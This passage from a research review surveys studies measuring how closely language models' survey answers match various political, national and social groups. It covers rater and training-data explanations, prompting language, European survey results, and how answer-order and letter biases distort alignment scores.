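*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), discussed in a later section, also found a left lean in six models. *POW* (2025), which places models on an economic and a social axis, found that most were left and liberal by default, and that later models from most developers were more so. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, was at −5.1 on both axes. These positions are relative to the centre of a scale, not to the American public, so they are evidence of the lean's direction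 but not its size.

Models from developers other than OpenAI also have low overall scores. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, five models from the Claude, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen families answered OpinionQA questions five times each with no persona. They scored between 0.67 and 0.75. The evidence is thin because the study used 38 of the questions and scored the models on a held-out tenth of them.

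*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested the difference between base and tuned models better than the 2023 audit could. It compared three base models with their tuned versions, one pair from the Qwen3 family and two from Olmo 3, on 59 four-option questions from a 2019 Pew poll on economic inequality. The researchers collected 100 free-text answers to each question, instead of reading the probabilities of the option letters, and used another language model to assign each answer to an option. They gave base models the question as a line in an interview, and instructed tuned models to give a participant's answer and to "reflect the full range of American opinion".

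The base model came closer to the public than the tuned version in every pair. Converted to the 0-to-1 Wasserstein score, the base models' results were all about 0.87. The tuned 7-billion-parameter Olmo scored 0.86. The two larger tuned models each scored 0.78, worse than the 0.82 for uniform guessing, even when explicitly asked for variety.

But the base models' advantage over the guesser depends on how error is measured. By total variation, which ignores the order of the options, their errors were between 0.236 and 0.253, close to the guesser's 0.251. The models' answers seem to have fallen in roughly the right part of the scale without matching the exact share for each option.

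The collapse onto a few answers also appears in these newer models. Across all the prompts in the study, including those that named a group, a tuned model's replies had 8 to 14 times as much overlap in their word pairs as its base model's replies, even though Grief-Albert and colleagues had raised the tuned models' temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety. Tuning did not remove the information about how people divide, however. When asked for the percentage of Americans who chose each option, the tuned Olmo models did better than their base versions, and the two Qwen models were about equal.

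The evidence for the other group patterns is older. Graham and colleagues compare GPT-4.1 only with parties and ideological groups, so their audit can't show whether a 2025 model is still closer to richer and better-educated people, or still further from people over 65. Their results do give some reason to expect that a model's lean varies by topic. After extra training on left-leaning answers about economics, GPT-4.1 was closer to Democrats than to Republicans by 0.21 on one set of gun questions and 0.14 on economic inequality, but equally close to both parties on race and on trust in science.

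### Whether the raters explain the lean

The lean in OpenAI's tuned models may come from the raters whose judgements shaped them, since those raters resembled the groups whose opinions the models matched most closely. The raters whom OpenAI described in 2022 were mostly young, White or Southeast Asian, and college-educated, and almost none were 65 or over. But Santurkar and colleagues did not conclude that the raters caused the lean, because OpenAI had not disclosed who rated its commercial models.

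Other developers have disclosed similar workforces, but later gave less detail. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), the raters for a 2022 Anthropic study all lived in the United States. About 68 percent were White, about 80 percent were 45 or younger and more than 70 percent had a degree. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic said only that it works with platforms that engage and manage data workers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that developers' reports often give partial reasons, or none, for how they choose raters and combine their judgements. Without those details, nobody outside a company can check whether changing the raters changes which groups a model agrees with most.

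The 2023 scores only partly fit the explanation. Base models scored 0.024 to 0.028 higher with people aged 18 to 29 than with those over 65, but the difference was at most 0.012 for OpenAI's tuned models. If a shortage of older raters had made the models neglect older people, the gap should have been wider after tuning, not narrower.

A more direct test uses reward models, which learn from raters' choices and then score a language model's responses during training. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) had seven open reward models score each possible answer to 493 OpinionQA questions, then converted the scores into shares that add up to one. The models came closest to Southerners with little formal education, much like the base models of 2023. This counts against the simple version of the rater explanation, under which reward models should come closest to educated liberals, but it doesn't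 refute it. The seven models are not the ones used to train ChatGPT or Claude. And where scores barely differ between options, the resulting shares are nearly even, which could make the models look closest to the same groups whatever the raters thought.

Developers usually train a model first on example responses, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and then on preferences between responses. *Value Drifts* (2025) traced models through both stages and found that the first sets most of a model's values. Common preference datasets then change little, because their preferred and rejected responses express similar values. Preference data with a wider gap in values could override the first stage. Text-davinci-002 is consistent with this account. According to the 2023 audit, it was tuned only by supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations, and it already leaned liberal. The people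 who worked on it may still have influenced its lean, but more through the demonstrations they wrote than through their preferences between responses.

The lean may begin even earlier, in the text used to train base models. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open model families and used language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most documents were neutral, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was between 1.66 and 2.55 in the pre-training data. It was 6.28 in the supervised fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, where 2.27 percent of documents leaned left and 0.36 percent leaned right.

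Ceron and colleagues then compared the positions in the data with the models' own answers to 239 statements from European voting guides. Across eight policy issues, the two correlated at 0.88, and most base models already showed the pattern. This is compatible with the 2023 finding that base models were closest to moderates, because that study measured how far a model's whole answer distribution is from a group's, while Ceron and colleagues recorded which side a model takes. A base model that slightly favours the left-leaning answer can still be closest to moderates if it spreads its answers widely. The correlation is based on only eight issues, and the models that classified the documents may be politically biased themselves.

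Graham and colleagues showed experimentally that a small amount of training data can change which party a model agrees with most. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 on small sets of questions and answers written by Claude Opus 4, then repeated the audit on each copy. Training on 200 right-leaning answers about economics reduced the difference between the scores for Democrats and Republicans from 0.047 to 0.008, while left-leaning answers to the same questions raised it to about 0.07. Another copy, trained on 100 answers that favoured country music and mentioned no parties, politicians or policies, scored 0.677 with Republicans and 0.619 with Democrats, reversing the original lean. No human raters took part in this training, so a model's closest party can change even if its raters stay the same. The experiment does not establish that OpenAI's own training data produced GPT-4.1's original lean.

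## Which countries and social groups the models agree with

In 2023, Durmus and colleagues extended the audit beyond the United States with GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of cross-national survey questions. They put the questions to one Anthropic model, which the company had tuned using human feedback and Constitutional AI, a method based on a written list of principles. With the default prompt, which contained only the survey question, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

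The researchers think the training data probably caused the lean, since most of the text was in English and most of the raters were North American. But to their surprise, the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect on which countries the model resembled. If the raters had caused the lean, more of their feedback should have strengthened it. The lean also remained even though some of the written principles encouraged the model to consider perspectives from outside the United States.

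An audit can compare a model with a country only on questions that pollsters asked there. Two countries' scores may therefore be based on different questions, which could explain part of the gap between them.

### Whether models resemble rich Western countries

Researchers often call populations like these WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Several later studies found the same lean with other models and methods.

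*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) compared OpenAI models with 107 countries and territories on the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel's map of cultural values. The map places countries by their people's answers to ten survey questions, such as whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. One axis runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of foreigners and support for gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular values. The researchers later extended the comparison to GPT-4o, from May 2024.

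All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The models all leaned towards self-expression about equally, but they differed on the traditional-secular axis, with no trend over time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were more secular, and GPT-4 Turbo was more traditional.

The prompts told the models to answer as "an average human being" or used similar wording, so they were not quite default prompts. If GPT-4o had taken the instruction literally, its answers should have been near the global average, but they were next to Finland's. The map also reduces ten answers to two coordinates, so a model can share Finland's position and still disagree with Finns on particular questions.

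*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) found that the moral judgements of many earlier or smaller models had almost no correlation with those of people in different countries, or a negative one. Advanced instruction-tuned models matched people's judgements much more closely, but they still matched Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries best.

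In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu compared eight models' answers with those of people in 66 countries and regions. Each model wrote a percentage for every answer option on 144 questions from the World Values Survey, and the researchers scored agreement with a formula based on the Wasserstein distance. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese developer, scored highest with the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and lowest with Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). China was among the six countries it matched worst, so a model's answers do not necessarily match those of people in the country where its developer is based.

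Slovakia and Mongolia came third and fourth, which does not fit the WEIRD pattern well. But a country can score high because its opinions are typical. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues averaged the answers of all countries and calculated how well this average matched each one. The average matched Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia better than DeepSeek-R1 did. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as the average did, and matched some developed countries better. It matched most other countries less well, especially developing countries such as Egypt, Libya and Myanmar. The lean towards rich countries is therefore clearer after this adjustment than in the raw ranking.

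These country patterns do not depend much on the order of the answer options. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the options, each model's new country scores correlated with the old ones at 0.966 or higher. Durmus and colleagues also shuffled them and reached largely the same conclusions. The date of the human answers matters more. On 75 questions asked in three successive waves of the World Values Survey, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were closest to the answers from the latest wave, from 2017 to 2022. That test covers only countries whose answers the models matched about as well as the global average did.

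### Naming a country in the question

In a second experiment, Durmus and colleagues asked the model how someone from a particular country, such as Russia or China, would answer each question. On average, the model's answers became most similar to those of people from that country, but on some questions they caricatured those people's views.

One question was whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31 percent of both Russians and Americans call it unacceptable. With the default prompt, the model put 67.3 percent on "depends on the situation" and 0.8 percent on "morally unacceptable". When the researchers asked how a Russian would answer, it put 73.9 percent on "unacceptable", moving from 30 points below the Russian share to 43 points above it. It put only 0.5 percent on "acceptable", although 42.1 percent of Russians chose that answer. Its written explanation referred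 to conservative views on sexuality, traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality.

The model also shifted in the wrong direction on some questions. With the default prompt, it mostly agreed that people are better off in a free market economy. When asked how someone from Turkey would answer, it switched to "mostly disagree", although a majority of Turkish respondents agree.

Tao and colleagues found similarly mixed results when they told models to answer as an average person born and living in a given country. GPT-4o's average distance from the countries on the map fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. The instruction helped for 71 percent of countries and territories. But the distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland and from 0.45 to 2.48 for Switzerland. A model's default answers can therefore resemble a population's even if the model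 imitates that population poorly when told to.

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa, Graham and Atari), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026, compared models' estimates of people's moral views with a survey of 90,802 people in 48 countries. The survey measured six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (fair reward for merit), loyalty, authority and purity (Dolan 2026, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*). The researchers asked several GPT models to estimate how the average person in each country would answer the same questions, and ran similar tests on Llama and Gemini models. Because the models were estimating other people's views, the results do not show which moral views the models express by default.

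The models overestimated moral concern in some Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Across countries, they tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity. Dolan reports that the errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. This is a different mistake from the Russian example, where the model exaggerated how many people disapprove.

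The human figures are also imperfect because the main sample came from an online survey, whose participants may be better educated and more internationally connected than their compatriots. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but this does not fully correct for those differences. They also surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries, using local languages, and prompted the models in those languages. The models still underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western populations. A later section covers prompts that describe a whole person, including simulated European respondents.

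### Asking in another language

People outside English-speaking countries often use chatbots in their own language, so Durmus and colleagues also asked the model their questions in Russian, Chinese and Turkish. The model translated the questions itself. Native speakers among the researchers rated 100 translations in each language, and the average ratings ranged from 4.62 to 4.88 out of 5.

Asking the model questions in another language did not make its answers most similar to those of people who speak that language. Its answers in Russian were still closer to those of people in the United States, Canada and some European countries than to those of Russians. In Turkish, it answered that people should be free to call publicly for violent protests, while 57 percent of Turkish respondents say the government should be able to prevent such calls. When the researchers asked in English how someone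 from Turkey would answer, the model chose the Turkish majority's view.

Liu and colleagues appeared to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested eight languages across ten countries, and writing the prompt in the language of a country's questionnaire raised that country's score in over 82 percent of 240 cases. Only a third of the 240 cases asked the question without other steering. In the rest, the prompt also told the model to answer as someone from that country, sometimes with five examples of how people there had answered. The table gives the eight models' average scores for the two countries the study reports in most detail.

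| Prompt | China, in English | China, in Chinese | Germany, in English | Germany, in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| Answer as a member of the country | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| The same, with five real examples | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.890 |

Language made a small but consistent difference. With no country named, it raised the average score by about 0.02 for both China and Germany. The improvement was statistically significant in three of the eight models for China and four for Germany. GPT-5's score for Germany fell from 0.883 to 0.880.

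The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the researchers measured different things. Durmus and colleagues checked whether prompting a model in a language made its speakers' country the closest match, while Liu and colleagues checked whether that country's score rose at all. DeepSeek-R1's score with China rose from 0.817 to 0.850 when the model was prompted in Chinese, but this was still well below the 0.897 it scored with the United States in English.

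The methods also differ. The later study took its questions from the survey's official translations and included only countries where the survey had run in a single language. It also tested newer, more multilingual models. Perhaps most importantly, it asked models to write percentages, while the 2023 audit used the probabilities they assigned to the answer letters. A model that writes percentages in Chinese may be estimating what Chinese speakers think. That could raise China's score without changing the answer the model would give a Chinese user who asked for its view. Because the studies differ in so many ways, they can't show which difference matters most.

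A more recent experiment isolates the effect of language, though it measures political neutrality instead of agreement with a population. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, such as immigration and public transport. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. The researchers turned each passage into a list of numbers that represents its content, then trained a simple classifier to tell the model's arguments for the position from those against it. The classifier placed the neutral passages between the two sides, and their average position is the neutral point.

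Most of the variation in these positions, 88 percent, was among the ten passages that each model wrote in the same language on the same topic. Of the remaining 12 percent, language accounted for 62 percent, topic for 26 percent and the choice of model for 12 percent, so changing the language moved the neutral point more than changing the model did.

Each of those ten passages came from a differently worded request. Amayuelas and colleagues attribute the 88 percent to wording, because the split stayed the same when they set the temperature to 0, which removes nearly all random choice. But they also calculate that the prompts can account for at most 45.3 percent of this variation, so the attribution is less certain than their summary implies.

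Nearly all of the language effect depended on the topic. No language made the models lean the same way on every topic, and two languages that gave very different results on one topic could give similar or reversed results on another. The pattern matched known cultural values and a classification of countries into civilisations no better than chance. This is a reason not to assume that changing the language moves a model towards the views of the people who speak it.

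The pattern was similar in all 11 models, possibly in part because every model received the same translated phrases. To estimate how much a different translation might matter, the researchers swapped near-synonyms such as "about" and "regarding" within a language. These swaps moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, compared with 0.284 for a change of language and 0.085 for a change of model. A different translation would need to have a considerably larger effect than a synonym swap to explain the whole difference between languages.

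### Europeans by country and social group

Wightman and colleagues scored each respondent to the European Social Survey individually, which let them look at countries and social groups together and see differences that a country's average hides. They tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral. The respondents lived in 29 European countries and Israel and took part in 2023 and 2024.

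The researchers did not use the World Values Survey for two reasons. Its questions and results have been public for so long that models have probably learned them, so a close match between a model's answers and the survey results might partly reflect memorization. Some of its measures of values are also hard to compare across countries outside the advanced democracies. Earlier research found that the European survey's questions on personal values have fewer of these comparison problems.

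Each respondent's score reflects how close their answers are to a model's most frequent answer to each question. Because overall scores differed widely between models, the researchers compared groups by subtracting each model's overall average from the group's average for that model, then averaging the differences over the ten models. The patterns were similar enough across models for this single figure to be informative, even though the models were developed in three different parts of the world.

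| Trait | Closer to the models | Further from the models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Sweden | Bulgaria | 0.0896 |
| Religion | Protestants | Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians | 0.051 |
| How people feel about their household income | Most comfortable | Least comfortable | 0.0385 |
| Gender | Women | Men | 0.0095 |

On a five-option question, the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was roughly 0.4 of the distance between adjacent options. The gender gap was about a tenth as large, and it reversed for Claude Opus 4.7. The gap between the highest and lowest countries was larger than the gap between groups within any social trait.

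Agreement rose with education, and noticeably so between master's degrees and doctorates. It was also higher among people with higher incomes, white-collar workers and people who had grown up without financial difficulties, and it tended to be lower among unemployed people. Audits of Americans several years earlier had found that the opinions of two of OpenAI's early tuned models were closest to those of wealthy and well-educated people. The European results show the same tendency in models from 2025 and 2026.

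Religious people scored lower than non-religious people, and Muslims had the lowest score of any social group, 0.035 below average. In the American results, too, OpenAI's tuned models scored lowest with the most frequent churchgoers. People who did not feel part of their country's ethnic majority scored 0.01 below average. The difference by immigration background was only 0.0068.

The results for age match the American ones less closely. On average, the youngest and oldest Europeans scored below the rest, but this average combines models with opposite patterns. How far older people's opinions are from a model's depends mainly on which model it is.

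More privileged groups did not always score higher. People on farms or in the countryside scored 0.0145 above average, higher than residents of big cities. People who spend the most time online and people who spend the least both scored above average. The first result might be expected if heavy internet users wrote more of the training text.

The choice of questions may explain much of the religious gap. Of the 47 questions in the original selection, 11 concern gender equality or gay men and lesbians. Most models either refused to answer these or favoured equal rights, which puts them further from people with traditional views. Wightman and colleagues suggest that these questions could also explain the difference between women and men.

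The gaps in the table also overlap. Protestants are most numerous in northern Europe, and Orthodox Christians in countries such as Bulgaria, Greece and Serbia. The difference between the two religious groups may therefore partly reflect differences between countries, or the other way round.

### Separating countries from their social make-up

If graduates everywhere agreed more with the models and Bulgaria had fewer graduates than Sweden, Bulgaria would have lower average agreement even if graduates in both countries were equally close to the models. Wightman and colleagues tested this kind of explanation by reweighting the respondents so that every country had a roughly similar mix of people on the 15 social traits. They gave more weight to people whose traits were unusual for their country but common in the whole sample.

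The countries' averages hardly moved closer together, as they should have if the mix of people had caused the differences between countries. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country averages, a measure of how far apart they are, fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241. The largest relative reduction was 15 percent, for Mistral Large. The results were broadly the same when the researchers handled the most unusual respondents differently, although Israel's average changed noticeably.

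Reweighting made countries more alike on every trait, but sizeable differences in religious denomination remained. Since denomination had the largest gap of any social trait, some of the apparent effect of country could be an effect of religion. Reweighting also cannot adjust for traits the researchers did not include.

They then tried to predict each respondent's score from country, from the 15 social traits, and from both. They tested the predictions on respondents left out of the fitting and measured the share of variance explained, which is 0 percent if the predictions do no better than guessing the average for everyone and 100 percent if they are always right.

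Country alone explained from 7.3 percent (Mistral Large) to 27.8 percent (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variance between individuals, and between 15 and 22 percent for most models. This was about as much as the 15 social traits explained together, or more. Country and social traits combined explained much more than either did alone, from 27.8 percent (DeepSeek V4) to 42.8 percent (Claude Opus 4.7), so each explains some variance that the other does not. Even with both, more than half of the variance remained unexplained.

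Except for Mistral Large, considering combinations of traits did little to improve predictions of the scores. A method that could detect, for example, an extra effect of being both poor and religious did only slightly better than one that added up the separate effects. The social differences also seem to follow much the same pattern across Europe.

How much country mattered in the predictions depended heavily on which questions the audit included. The researchers repeated the predictions using only the 21 questions about fictional people, which cover general values such as independence, tradition and helping others. The full set also covers opinions on topics such as climate change, the European Union and adoption by same-sex couples.

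On the narrower set of questions, country explained much less of the variance for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, and it mattered less relative to the social traits. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model for which country still explained much more than the traits did. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the broader questions partly capture a country's political climate and media. Two people can both value fairness and still disagree about a fine for companies that pay women less. They would look similar in an audit of general values but not in an audit of opinions, so the two kinds of audit could lead to different conclusions about whether nationality or social position matters more.

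All of these results come from English prompts with one wording per question. The resampling of models' answers described earlier does not test other wordings or languages. Amayuelas and colleagues found variation among differently worded requests, which is a reason to want such a test.

### Answers near the middle of the scale

The two models with the highest overall scores in the European audit, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, are also the two that tend to answer at the midpoint of the scale. If every scale runs from 0 to 1, a model that always answers 0.5 gets a score with each respondent of 1 minus the average distance of that person's answers from the middle. The score is 0.8 for someone whose answers are on average 0.2 from the middle, and 0.6 for someone whose answers are on average 0.4 away. Such a model's score therefore measures how strongly people express their opinions, whichever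 side they take.

Some groups choose the ends of the scale more often than others, so a model's tendency to answer near the middle could create false differences between groups. The midpoint baseline described earlier could not reproduce the gaps found with the real models. Wightman and colleagues also compared each respondent's score with how extreme that person's answers were. For Mistral Large and Claude Opus 4.6, people with more extreme answers had clearly lower scores, which suggests that these models favour the middle.

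These checks are better evidence for the gaps between groups than for the high overall scores of particular models. Mistral Large and Claude Opus 4.7 also had the smallest differences between countries, with standard deviations of 0.0168 and 0.0205. One would expect this of models that often avoid taking a side, since a neutral answer is about as far from Swedes' opinions as from Bulgarians' if both hold their opinions equally strongly. Claude Opus 4.6 does not fit this explanation, because it had the third-highest overall score but the largest differences between countries, with a standard deviation of 0.0315.

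## Answer order, option labels and the possibility of random answering

A model's choice between survey answers can depend on the order of the options or the letters next to them, as well as their content. If these effects are large enough, an alignment score mostly measures how a model handles multiple-choice questions, and some groups may appear close to the model only because of how the score works.

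Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues made this argument in 2023 and revised it in 2024. They put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey to 43 language models, ranging from small ones such as GPT-2 to GPT-4. They used the same kind of prompt as Santurkar and colleagues, read the probabilities of the answer letters, and compared them with the 2019 answers of about 3.2 million people.

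The questions concern facts such as a person's sex, income and health insurance. This is unusual for an audit, but it makes for a good test because people's answers are much more evenly divided on some questions than on others. The population is split almost equally by sex, while most people answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. The researchers measured this spread with normalised entropy,

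$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

where $k$ is the number of options and $p_i$ is the share of answers that option $i$ receives. Entropy is 1 when all options are equally common and 0 when everyone gives the same answer. A 95–5 split has an entropy of 0.29.

Each model's answers had similar entropy across questions. If a model responded to the content of the questions, the entropy should be high on some and low on others. Entropy depended much more on the model than on the question, and larger models tended to have higher entropy.

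### The preference for "A"

Most of this pattern came from a preference for particular letters or positions, especially the letter A. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues illustrate this with a model answering the question about giving birth. When the options are "A. Yes" and "B. No", the model gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11. When the options are swapped, it gives A 0.80 and B 0.15. After rescaling, the model puts 88 percent on "yes" in the first order and 84 percent on "no" in the second, because it favors A in both.

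The researchers define A-bias as

$$\text{A-bias} = \bar{P}(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

where $\bar{P}(\text{A})$ is the probability of the letter A, averaged over the possible orders of the answers. If only content mattered, A-bias would be zero, because each answer is labelled A equally often. In the illustration, A averages 0.86, so the A-bias is 0.36. The highest possible value with two options is 0.5.

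All the models were substantially biased toward option A. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in instruction-tuned models as in base models. This helps explain why entropy rose with model size, since a small model that nearly always picks A has low entropy on every question. The order of the options can therefore determine which population a model seems to represent. Reversing the answers to the question about sex could change GPT-2's apparent population from mostly male to mostly female.

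Since A normally comes first, these results could reflect a preference for the letter or for the position. To distinguish the two, the researchers ran a further test on smaller open models, shuffling letters and positions independently so that an option labelled B could come first. Letter preferences were more common than position preferences and remained common at every model size, while position preferences weakened in larger models.

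One possible reason models favour the label A is that "A" often begins an English sentence. To test this, the researchers replaced the label B with I, which begins sentences even more often, and small models then favoured I. When the researchers used letters of similar frequency, such as R, S and N, letter preferences became somewhat less common but position preferences grew, so changing the labels does not solve the problem.

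### What remains after averaging over orders

Survey researchers deal with order effects by showing the options to different respondents in different orders. With a model, researchers can ask the question in every possible order, match each letter to the answer it stood for, and average the results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this average the adjusted response. In the illustration, it is 52 percent "yes" and 48 percent "no". A question with four options has 24 possible orders. To limit costs, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used at most 50 orders per question for OpenAI's models.

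After adjustment, base models' responses had an entropy of about 1 on every question, so they were nearly uniform. Entropy was no longer related to model size.

A uniform adjusted response shows only that the content of the options had little effect on the model's choice, so the models were not necessarily choosing at random. A model that always picks A is completely predictable, but its adjusted response is exactly uniform because each answer is labelled A equally often.

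The entropy of instruction-tuned models' answers varied more between questions, but tuning clearly brought the answers closer to the census only in the larger models. GPT-4 came closest, but even its adjusted responses were closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

That count depends partly on the formula. The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's answers to the census, which heavily penalises a model for giving too much probability to rare answers. Suppose 5 percent of people answer "yes" and a model gives "yes" a probability of 25 percent. The model is 20 percentage points from the population and 25 from an even split. But its divergence is 0.32 from the population and only 0.19 from an even split, so by this measure its answer is closer to random guessing.

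The broader finding also held when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues replaced the census questions with the opinion questions used by Santurkar and colleagues and by Durmus and colleagues, and replaced this formula with those audits' own scores. Every model they tested was closer to a uniform guesser than to any of the US groups or national populations. They left OpenAI's models out of these tests because of the cost. Results on the open models were similar with eight other prompts, including one that told the model to answer as if it lived in a US household.

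The researchers also had models fill in the whole census questionnaire, with each prompt including the model's earlier answers. They trained a classifier to tell the completed questionnaires from real census records. The classifier was right more than 90 percent of the time for every model, even after they randomised the option order. This is a stricter test than comparing one question at a time, because a questionnaire can contain individually plausible answers that rarely occur together.

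### Why groups with flat answers look best represented

If a model's answers are close to uniform, its alignment score with a group mostly measures how close the group's answers are to uniform. Suppose a question has four ordered options. A divided group splits 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent across them, and a more united group splits 70, 20, 10 and 0 percent. A model that guesses uniformly chooses each option 25 percent of the time, so it scores as more aligned with the divided group.

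For the divided group, the gaps between the cumulative shares are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05. They add up to 0.20, so the Wasserstein score is 1 − 0.20/3, or 0.93. For the united group, the gaps are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.25, and the score is 0.63. The divided group looks much better represented, although the guesser has no information about either group.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the real surveys. The models better matched groups whose answers had higher entropy, and the relationship was roughly linear after averaging over answer orders.

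This changes the interpretation of several findings from the first US audit. All the base models in that audit matched moderates and people on low incomes best, and in the same surveys these groups' answers were the closest to uniform of any ideological or income group. People aged 65 and over and widowed people, whom the models matched poorly, gave the answers furthest from uniform of any age or marital-status group. The low scores of older people are real, but they do not show that the models express younger people's opinions, because a model that ignored the content of every question would produce the same ranking.

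However, the entropy pattern does not prove that a model has no lean. Suppose a model's answer distribution is a mixture, with 80 percent of the weight on a uniform distribution and 20 percent on the united group's answers. The model leans only toward the united group, but its answer shares are 34, 24, 22 and 20 percent, and it scores 0.98 with the divided group and 0.71 with the united group. The united group would become the closer match only if its weight reached about 60 percent.

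One way to look for such a lean is to subtract the uniform guesser's score with each group from the model's score with that group. In this example, the model beats the guesser by 0.05 for the divided group and by 0.07 for the united group. The larger margin correctly identifies the united group as the source of the model's opinions, even though the model's raw score is higher with the divided group.

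### Whether option order explains the liberal lean

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that order and label bias could also explain why OpenAI's later tuned models looked closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people. Their evidence comes from tuned versions of Llama: Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct. With the options in their original order, these models' scores did not follow the entropy of the groups' answers. After the researchers averaged over option orders, the scores followed it much as the base models' scores did.

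A fixed answer order could make a model falsely appear to lean toward some groups' opinions. If the surveys often list "a great deal" or "major problem" first, a model that tends to pick option A will more closely match groups that choose such strong answers. Averaging over different orders removes this effect.

Santurkar and colleagues had already repeated their audit with shuffled options and reported that the overall trends stayed the same. They used one random order per question instead of averaging over many, so position could still affect each answer. But over 1,498 questions, a favoured letter should fall about equally often on answers typical of Democrats and answers typical of Republicans, so it should not create much of a gap between the parties.

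The table gives each model's score with Democrats minus its score with Republicans. A positive number means that the model was closer to Democrats.

| Model | Original order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| j1-grande (base) | −0.005 | −0.001 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) | +0.019 | −0.011 |
| davinci (base) | +0.012 | −0.003 |
| text-ada-001 (tuned) | −0.009 | −0.003 |
| text-davinci-001 (tuned) | +0.011 | +0.034 |
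| text-davinci-002 (tuned) | +0.020 | +0.044 |
| text-davinci-003 (tuned) | +0.039 | +0.047 |

The lean of AI21's tuned model reversed when the options were shuffled, so option order seems to explain it. This weakens what had looked like the audit's cleanest comparison of a model before and after tuning.

By contrast, OpenAI's three tuned davinci models leaned more strongly when the options were shuffled. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.708 with liberals, 0.687 with moderates and 0.639 with very conservative people. It also remained closer to people with incomes of $100,000 or more (0.692) than to those with incomes under $30,000 (0.674). If the entropy explanation were right, the income order would be reversed and moderates would score highest. The explanation does fit the low scores of people aged 65 and over.

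The evidence that option order did not cause the lean is therefore fairly strong for these OpenAI models, but weaker for tuned models in general. Averaging over all orders would be a stricter test, because any answers that text-davinci-003 gave based on position would then spread evenly across the options. Santurkar and colleagues did not do this, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues left text-davinci-003 out of their tests on opinion questions.

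Shuffling the options also lowered overall agreement. Text-davinci-002's score fell from 0.742 to 0.682 with Republicans and from 0.762 to 0.726 with Democrats. Some of this drop may have occurred because the people surveyed had seen the options in a logical order, and people's answers can depend on order too.

### Whether newer models still ignore the content

The free-text comparison by Grief-Albert and colleagues suggests that newer base models may still do little better than guessing. The larger tuned models in that comparison instead gave answers that were too concentrated.

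*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Political Compass Test, gives clearer evidence that larger tuned models respond to content. The test has 62 statements, each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Scores on its economic and social axes run from −10 (left or libertarian) to +10 (right or authoritarian). The researchers reconstructed the test's unpublished scoring rule by submitting 372 sets of random answers to its website.

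They calculated that a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis. The effects of disagreeing with everything cancel out only on the economic axis. The model would therefore look clearly authoritarian without having responded to the content of any statement.

To remove this effect, Debevc and colleagues averaged over four versions of each question: the original, one with the answer labels reversed, one with the options reversed, and one with both reversed. A model that chooses only by letter or position then scores at the centre of the compass. The smallest of the eight models they tested, from Google's Gemma 3 family, scored there under every condition, a result that could be mistaken for centrist political views.

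Most of the models still leaned left and libertarian on average. Letter and position preferences can't easily explain this, because the averaging cancels them, but it doesn't remove a tendency to agree with statements, which could contribute. If always disagreeing gives +4.36 on the social axis and always agreeing cancels it, always agreeing must give about −4.36, well into the libertarian half. Always agreeing would leave the economic score at zero, so a tendency to agree could explain part of the libertarian lean but not the left lean.

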